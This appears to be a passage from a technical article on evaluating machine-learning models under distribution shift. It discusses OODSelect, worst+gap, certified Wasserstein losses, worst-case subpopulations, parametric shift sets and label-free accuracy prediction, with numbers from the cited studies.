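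Stanford HAI lists three recommendations from the study: prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging over data sets, and reconsider selection rules that don't reflect the intended use. The first makes sense for comparing methods for removing shortcuts, but it makes less sense for learning how a satellite model will do next year, since FMoW measures this directly whether or not a line appears. Choosing data sets because the best current models do badly on them also carries some of the risks of adversarial filtering.

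### How OODSelect searches for hidden failures

A data set on which out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy may still contain examples on which a shortcut fails. Stanford HAI describes a collection of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Other hospitals use chest tubes too, so a classifier that relies on them could score well at a new hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

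Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples without knowing the shortcut in advance. It works as follows:

1. Train many varied models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy on the probit scale. The number ranged from 710 for CivilComments to 4,200 for VLCS.
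2. Make a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. Enter 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

 corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

The last term, with strength λ, keeps the total weight close to S. The search uses 60% of the models, with 20% used to choose the best search settings and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

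A simple calculation with accuracies that aren't probit-transformed shows how pooling can hide a negative correlation. Across models, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a set of examples is the average of the covariances between ID accuracy and correctness on each example. An image contributes a positive number if better models get it right more often, and a negative number if they get it wrong more often. The pooled correlation is positive whenever the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. OODSelect searches for a subset of examples in which the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones.

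The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from location L46 in Terra Incognita, but −0.77 on 1,000 images that OODSelect picked. Salaudeen and colleagues also trained models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on the whole test collection and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, though their detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size.

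They treat correlations of −0.3 or below as inverse. The table shows the largest inverse subset they report for each data set, with figures from the detailed results. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme ones.

| Test data | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
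| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
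| PACS, sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for CivilComments and for chest X-rays, where the rank correlation was −0.87 on a subset of 50,000, but not for hospital 5 or PACS. In those two, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the inverse pattern. On the 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, the rank correlation was only −0.22.

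#### Random, difficult and distant examples

Random subsets had strongly positive correlations except at very small sizes, as expected. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested subsets of the examples that the most models got wrong. The correlation was usually close to zero for small subsets. They conclude that OODSelect finds something other than general difficulty. However, if every model gets an image wrong, accuracy on that image doesn't vary between models, so it can't correlate with anything, whatever the reason for the errors. In larger subsets of these examples, the correlation fell as low as −0.44 on chest X-rays and reached −0.51 with 500 images from hospital 5.

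Selecting the images least like the training data didn't work either. Salaudeen and colleagues measured distance with CLIP, and the correlation on the most distant images was often positive, for example 0.52 on ten images from PACS. The images on which a shortcut fails need not look unusual, as with the reversed domain of Colored MNIST.

### How much the subsets prove

The size of an inverse subset is easy to misread. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B, and both are tested on 1,000 OOD images. Both are right on 600 images, only A is right on 250, only B is right on 100, and neither is right on 50. A leads by 85% to 70%. If we remove the 250 images that only A gets right, B leads by 93% to 80% on the remaining 750. This inverse subset contains three-quarters of the test set, although only B is right on just a tenth of the test set.

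With hundreds of models, the search works only if there are images on which weaker models do better fairly consistently. But it can still enlarge the subset by adding images that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. The 77% figure for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients harmed by a shortcut.

#### Searching after the fact

A search through 71,433 images for a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance among the models it uses. A chance pattern should disappear in other models, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on models not used in the search. Related networks could still behave alike, so in a further test they allowed each family of architectures, such as ResNets, in either the search or the final measurement, but not both. On chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

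These checks use new models but the same images. They make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of the models used in the search, but they don't show which new patients a model will fail. Predicting that would require describing the subset in terms of recognizable features and then testing the description on new images.

Salaudeen and colleagues ran a separate search for each subset size and report that subsets of neighbouring sizes overlap more than random subsets would. This overlap shows that the search is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the examples have anything meaningful in common, because each search used the same images and correlations.

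The best evidence that the selection is meaningful comes from the medical records. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest region or with conditions of the membrane around the lungs. One category of these membrane conditions, "Pleural Other", appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole test collection. The difference is statistically significant but modest, so the category can explain only part of the selection.

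Most of the other data sets have no comparable records. In Terra Incognita, the excluded images include bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe how the subsets differed. They acknowledge that this did not give reliable results; one description for the photographs in VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic". They add that people may be unable to see or name many of the features that models use.

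#### Wrong labels as another explanation

Label errors can create inverse subsets without any shortcut. Suppose models train on grey digits with the labels of Colored MNIST, a quarter of which are flipped. Models that recognise digits better have higher ID accuracy but do worse on the flipped images, because their correct predictions count as errors. The flipped quarter of the test set is therefore an inverse subset, and adding correctly labelled images could extend it to almost half of the test set.

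An experiment with vision-language models, which connect images with text, provides some evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause of the inverse pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without training them on the benchmark data. Models with higher accuracy on the ID data also tended to have higher accuracy on the subsets OODSelect had picked, with correlations ranging from 0.62 for VLCS to 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If wrong labels were the main cause, better models should have done worse on those images however they had been trained. This evidence is weaker if the vision-language models perform poorly on the tasks.

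We would also expect these positive correlations if the other models had learned shortcuts from the benchmark's training data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the correlations as evidence that vision-language models are robust. Both sets of images may be new to these models, or both may have been in their pretraining data. In either case, the comparison isn't between familiar and unfamiliar domains.

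### Whether a correlation that helps on average is spurious

Natural data can carry the same bias into both training and test domains. Salaudeen and colleagues make this point in response to the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it still improves accuracy across a whole new domain. A link between occupation and gender, for example, may hold in both domains and raise the average score, while models that rely on it make worse predictions for people who don't fit the pattern.

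In the Colored MNIST domain where colour agrees with the label on 80% of images, following colour gives higher overall accuracy than following shape. But on the remaining 20%, following colour gives 0% accuracy, while following shape still gives 75%. Colour is therefore the better choice for minimising total errors, but not for someone who needs accurate predictions on that 20%.

Any imperfect cue is wrong on some examples, even if nobody would call it spurious. Whether those errors deserve a separate score depends largely on what the examples have in common. Patients with an untreated collapsed lung are a recognizable group, and a classifier that relies on chest tubes systematically fails them. A hospital can do little with a set of images that have nothing in common except that better models get them wrong.

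Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on new benchmarks and using large inverse subsets as additional test sets, and they have released the subsets they found. In their preprint, they describe accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of pooling different examples. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. A score on a released subset should be reported with the overall score, because the subset leaves out many of the examples on which the better models did well. As with adversarial filtering, a new model could also gain on the subset just by making different errors.

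## Estimating worst-case performance from few domains

OODSelect searches existing test data. Benchmark designers can't measure how badly a model would do on domains missing from that data, so they have to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the worst score among the held-out domains, which can be too high or too low.

### Two opposite errors

With few domains, the worst observed error is usually too low. Suppose a model's error rates on different domains follow a uniform distribution between a and b. As Hwang and colleagues show, the expected maximum over K randomly drawn domains is

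(a + bK)/(K + 1),

which falls short of b by (b − a)/(K + 1). If errors range from 10% to 50%, the worst of four domains has an expected error of 42%, and the worst of 48 has 49.2%. The shortfall is much larger when failures are rare, because four random domains will usually include none of the domains where the model fails.

With many small domains, the worst observed error usually overestimates the true worst-case error. If a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of 20 domains, and each domain has 100 test examples, chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the 20 will then be about 72.5% on average and the highest about 87.5%, even though the model does equally well on all of them. With 25 examples per domain, the expected minimum drops to about 65%, and with 1,000 it rises to about 77.6%.

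Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe this upward bias in measures of how unequally a model treats demographic groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. Groups can be tiny. In a common income data set, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people. For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is known exactly:

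expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. On average, this would remove all of the apparent variation in the example with 20 domains. The bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many resampled copies of the data, needs a second correction because resampling adds more sampling variance. On the income data, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

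### Confidence intervals and split samples

The simplest precaution is to report a confidence interval for each domain, but ordinary 95% intervals don't account for picking the worst of 20 domains. If the 20 intervals are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. Raising the confidence level of each interval to 99.75% gives at least 95% confidence that all 20 contain their true values. In that case, the true accuracy on the worst of these domains lies between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. However, the intervals become much wider. For a measured accuracy of 72.5% on 100 examples, the margin of error grows from about 8.8 points to about 13.5.

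Another remedy is to split each domain's test examples in half, use the first half to find the worst domain, and report that domain's score on the second half. If 20 domains all have a true accuracy of 80%, the reported score averages 80%, because the chance errors that made one domain look worst on the first half don't affect its score on the second.

One way to estimate worst-case accuracy is to split each domain's examples in half, pick the domain with the lowest accuracy on the first half, and report its accuracy on the second. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen domain, which may not be the worst one. Suppose 19 domains have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 70%. With 50 examples per half, the 70% domain is picked only about half the time, so the reported score averages about 75%. The lowest domain accuracy when all 100 examples per domain are used averages about 69%, which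 happens to be much closer to the true 70%. Splitting is therefore safer for showing that a particular domain is bad than for estimating how bad the worst one is.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for randomized experiments, where researchers who pick the treatment that looks best tend to overestimate its effect. This bias is largest when samples are small and treatments are nearly tied. When one treatment is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate is often more accurate, because corrections and sample splitting add variance. The reversed Colored MNIST domain is such a case, because noise could not plausibly make 10% accuracy look like 80%.

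Medical data often have too few patients for any of these remedies to work well. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that no specialized training method consistently beat ERM across patient subgroups. But small subgroups made the estimates imprecise, and the tests may have lacked the power to detect real differences.

### Predicting the next domain

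Someone who will use a model at one new site may care more about its performance on the next domain than on the worst of all domains. If the K test domains and the next domain are independent draws from the same meta-distribution, a fixed model has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of doing worse on the next domain than on all K. That is 20% with four test domains and 5% with 19. This bound holds however errors vary across domains, but it doesn't limit how much worse the model could do on the next domain.

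In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues extend this reasoning to collections where the same domains must be used for both training and testing. They train on some domains, measure the error on each of the others, repeat this for different splits and pool the errors. Quantiles of the pooled errors then give an interval that contains the error on a new domain with a guaranteed probability.

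The domains are groups of experimental subjects, and the task is to predict the guaranteed amount of money that a person considers as good as a given lottery. Each error is divided by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new group itself, because some groups are harder to predict. The 81% interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for an economic model called cumulative prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine learning method. Flexible methods had predicted slightly better within most groups, so a test on familiar groups would have favoured the random forest despite its worse upper limit.

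When all the groups had faced the same lotteries, the intervals were nearly identical, so the random forest's disadvantage seems to come mainly from new kinds of lottery rather than new people. The guarantee fails if the next group comes from a different distribution, though Andrews and colleagues offer a modified procedure for that case.

### The worst+gap measure

Hwang and colleagues designed worst+gap to correct for the worst domains that a small collection misses. It takes the leave-one-domain-out errors on N domains and adds part of their spread to the worst one:

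worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2).

The table applies it to two algorithms tested on four domains.

| Errors on the held-out domains | Mean | Worst | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 12%, 14%, 30% | 16.5% | 30% | 30 + 20/2 = 40% |
| 17%, 17%, 18%, 20% | 18% | 20% | 20 + 3/2 = 21.5% |

The first algorithm does better on the mean, and the second does much better on worst+gap. The second also does better on the worst error alone, but the gap can change the ranking when the worst errors are closer together. On the Colored MNIST domains with 90%, 85% and 80% agreement, the colour classifier has errors of 10%, 15% and 20%, so its worst+gap is 30%. The shape classifier scores 25% and wins, although it does worse on both the mean and the worst error. If the agreement were 90%, 88% and 86%, the colour classifier would score 18% and win.

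The gap term also penalizes improvement on easy domains. If the first algorithm in the table cut its lowest error from 10% to 6%, its score would worsen from 40% to 42%. With three domains, the score can exceed 100%. For example, ERM's errors of 27.3%, 26.8% and 90.0% on Colored MNIST in DomainBed give a worst+gap of 153%.

#### What the two theorems assume

Hwang and colleagues support the measure with two theorems about a fixed model whose errors range from a to b over a very large number of domains. The first assumes that the errors are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ², the true worst error is (N + 1)/N times the worst observed error, plus or minus a remainder of order (b − a)/(Nδ). The gap between the worst and best errors enters only indirectly, through the range b − a in the remainder.

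The second theorem assumes that the worst observed error is always within (b − a)/N of b, and the best within (b − a)/N of a, so the true worst error can't exceed worst+gap. If errors are uniform, as in the first theorem, four random domains satisfy this assumption in only 43% of draws. Worst+gap can still be high enough when the assumption fails, so it reaches the true worst error in about 70% of all such draws. That share falls towards 63% as the number of domains grows, which makes worst+gap a rough correction rather than a reliable upper limit.

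Leave-one-domain-out testing also evaluates N different models instead of one fixed model. To handle this, Hwang and colleagues assume that adding a training domain never makes worst-case performance worse. This assumption failed for ERM in Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiments, where adding the +70% domain to training reduced accuracy on the reversed domain.

#### How well it tracks the true worst case

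To test the measure, Hwang and colleagues needed data sets in which they could calculate the true worst case. They made three with 101 domains each, in which a colour or a coloured line matches the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. They made two more by applying 15 kinds of image corruption to the four domains of PACS and of VLCS, giving 64 domains each. They then ranked 14 DomainBed algorithms on a few of the domains and compared that ranking with the ranking by worst error over all the domains. The table shows average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

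| Data set | Worst+gap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 12 set-ups | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Coloured cats and dogs, 3 set-ups | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, 3 set-ups | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| PACS with corruptions, 2 set-ups | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| VLCS with corruptions, 2 set-ups | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Worst+gap did better on all five data sets, but its lead was small on the two without an artificial shortcut. In a further test on PACS, where the available domains lacked one of the four styles, the correlations fell to 0.48 for worst+gap and 0.37 for the mean.

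In 36 runs on Colored MNIST, choosing the algorithm by worst+gap gave the lowest true worst-case error 25 times, and choosing by the mean did so 9 times. On cats and dogs, the algorithm chosen by worst+gap had a worst-case error 10.1 points above the best available, compared with 39.3 points above for the one chosen by the mean.

Much of this advantage may come simply from looking at the worst domain. On Colored MNIST, the worst error alone had a correlation of 0.75, slightly above that of worst+gap. Adding the gap term raised the correlation on the other two data sets where Hwang and colleagues tested the parts separately, from 0.56 to 0.64 on cats and dogs and from 0.45 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10.

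### Certified loss at a given distance

Worst+gap extrapolates from the domains in the collection. Other methods define a set of possible shifts and search it for the worst one. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) defines the set by distance. Its method, Cert-DG, needs a trained network, labelled examples from the training domains and a distance ρ. It measures distance between the network's features, the numbers that its last layer uses to classify an image.

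The distance is a Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the examples of one distribution have to move to match another. An example may move anywhere in the feature space but must keep its label. Cert-DG calculates the highest average loss of any distribution within ρ as follows:

1. Convert each labelled example into its features, z₀.
2. Set a price γ on movement, and move each example to the point z where its loss minus γ‖z − z₀‖² is highest.
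3. Adjust γ until the average squared movement equals ρ².
4. Report γρ² plus the average of the values reached in step 2.

This turns a search over infinitely many distributions into a search over a single number, γ, and one point per example. The search takes about a minute for 1,000 examples. Feature scales differ between networks, so Mehra and colleagues set the unit of distance separately for each network. A distance of 1 is how far the examples must move for each to reach the nearest point where the network misclassifies it, which reduces accuracy to zero.

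The experiments compared certified and measured losses for models trained on two domains each. WM and G2DM are training methods that align the features of the training domains. WM reduces the Wasserstein distance between the domains' features, and G2DM aligns them using networks trained to tell the domains apart.

| Test domain | Method | Accuracy | Measured loss | Certified loss at the same distance |
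|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 30° | WM | 92.1% | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| Digits rotated by 30° | G2DM | 93.9% | 0.24 | 4.54 |
| PACS art | WM | 73.2% | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| PACS art | G2DM | 75.7% | 1.16 | 11.57 |
| PACS photos | WM | 91.6% | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| PACS photos | G2DM | 89.6% | 0.45 | 11.23 |

G2DM did slightly better on the rotated digits but had more than twice the certified loss. Mehra and colleagues take the large gaps between measured and certified loss as evidence that much worse domains exist at the same distance. But the worst distribution may consist of features that no real image would produce, so the gaps don't show that such domains occur in practice. Restricting the search to features that some input could produce made little difference on rotated digits, but such an input need not be realistic. WM also has an advantage in this test because it trains with the same kind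 of distance that the certificate uses.

Training against the worst distributions narrowed the gap but sometimes lowered accuracy. With the strongest setting, WM's certified loss on the rotated digits fell from 1.87 to 0.87, and its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 86.9%. On art, the certified loss fell from 2.63 to 1.53, and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

The guarantee applies to a new domain only if that domain lies within distance ρ of the training distribution, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new domain. Examples must also keep their labels as they move, so the set of covered domains excludes any with a different mix of classes, such as a hospital where tumours are more common.

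### Worst-case subpopulations

The second approach needs no notion of distance. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the available data. The inputs are a finished model, labelled data it hasn't trained on, the share α and a set of attributes Z, such as age, race or region. If μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for people or images with attributes Z, the worst-case loss is

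W(α) = the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the data where it is highest.

This is the superquantile from the discussion of quantile risk, applied to attributes instead of domains.

μ(Z) can't be observed directly, and picking the examples with the highest measured losses would repeat the error from the start of this section. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore split the data. They train a second model on one part to predict the loss from Z, use it to find the share α of the other part with the highest predicted losses, and correct the predictions with the actual losses in that part. They then swap the parts and average the results. If there is enough data and the second model is accurate enough, this gives valid confidence intervals for W(α). A user can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which W(α) stays within it.

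The method was tested on predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients (α = 5%), the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as three more complex methods, even at this α.

The next experiment used FMoW, the satellite data from WILDS. Four models had similar accuracy on images from the training years. Li, Namkoong and Xia calculated W(α) on those images and then examined images from later years.

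| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

Average loss in the early years would have selected the IRM model, which had the lowest overall accuracy later. W(α) favoured the CLIP model, which turned out best. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison of four models, and the CLIP model had far more pretraining data than the others.

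W(α) also does not guarantee success on the later images, because it only covers mixtures of data the designer already has. Its value depends on which attributes Z includes. In an even pool of the 90% and 80% Colored MNIST domains, the colour classifier is wrong on 15% of red images and 15% of green ones. If Z is colour alone, its worst-case error is 15% for every α. If Z also includes the label, the 15% of images where colour and label disagree become a subpopulation with 100% error. The shape classifier's worst-case error is 25% either way, so which classifier looks safer depends on the choice of Z.

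### Shifts with a specified cause

Requiring a subpopulation to have a minimum size doesn't ensure that it is realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the example, 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones get the test. If a change in a hospital's testing policy can produce data matching any subpopulation smaller than 27% of the current data, the worst case is a policy no hospital would adopt, in which every healthy patient gets tested and no sick patient does.

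Their alternative is to specify what may change and by how much. The user names the attributes whose frequencies could shift, the other attributes they depend on, and a limit λ on the total change. For an attribute that is either present or absent, each parameter δ changes its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The method then looks for the combination of changes that harms the model most, using the approximation

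loss after the shift ≈ current loss + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

g describes how quickly the loss changes for small shifts, and H describes how that rate changes. Both come from the original data, so the method needs no data from a shifted domain. The approximation makes the search quick and reliable for small shifts. The bound on its error grows with the square of the shift, but it also depends on how the losses behave in the shifted domain, which the user doesn't observe.

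Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. With λ = 2, the worst shifts they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of these shifts raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. Accuracy was lower under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size, so random testing would have missed it. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23%.

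Thams and colleagues also tried reweighting the existing examples to imitate each shift and searching for the shift with the lowest estimated accuracy. The estimate for the shifts this search chose was 82.1%, but their true accuracy was 88.9%. They suggest that the search tended to select shifts with noisy estimates, much as the lowest of 20 noisy domain scores is usually too low. The approximation was closer, with an estimate of 86.3% for the shifts it selected and a true accuracy of 87.4%.

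The method's main assumption is that the user has named the right changes and recorded the relevant attributes. It can make bald women more common in the data, but it can't change how they look in photographs. A new scanner that alters every image is therefore outside the set of changes being tested, and a small worst-case loss would give false confidence about performance on that scanner's images.

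### Predicting performance without labels

All three methods have to guess which shifts might occur. Once a model reaches a new hospital, the hospital's images are usually available before anyone has labelled them. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such unlabelled data can predict performance. They applied ten prediction methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. For each test set, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across the models.

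The table shows two of the better methods. Confidence thresholding learns a confidence cut-off on validation data, then predicts accuracy from the share of new examples where the model's confidence is above the cut-off. The agreement method predicts accuracy from how often different models give the same answer. The last column shows how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

| Test data | Confidence thresholding | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
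|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, hardest group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, hardest group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, and much less reliably on natural shifts. One method based on predicted labels had a correlation of 0.99 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images and −0.88 on Waterbirds. The direction of the correlation isn't predictable; if it were, a strong negative correlation would be as useful as a positive one.

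Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on the hardest groups. In CelebA, models learn to associate blond hair with women and misclassify blond men with high confidence, so their confidence doesn't reveal the errors. When Yu and colleagues tested each object category in PACS separately, where there was no strong spurious correlation, average correlations for five methods ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Label-free prediction is therefore least reliable for the failures that a worst-case test is meant to find.

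Even a high rank correlation only helps with choosing between models. Finding out whether the best one is accurate enough for a new hospital usually requires labeling some of that hospital's images. If those images are a random sample and the model's true accuracy is 80%, 100 labels give a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.
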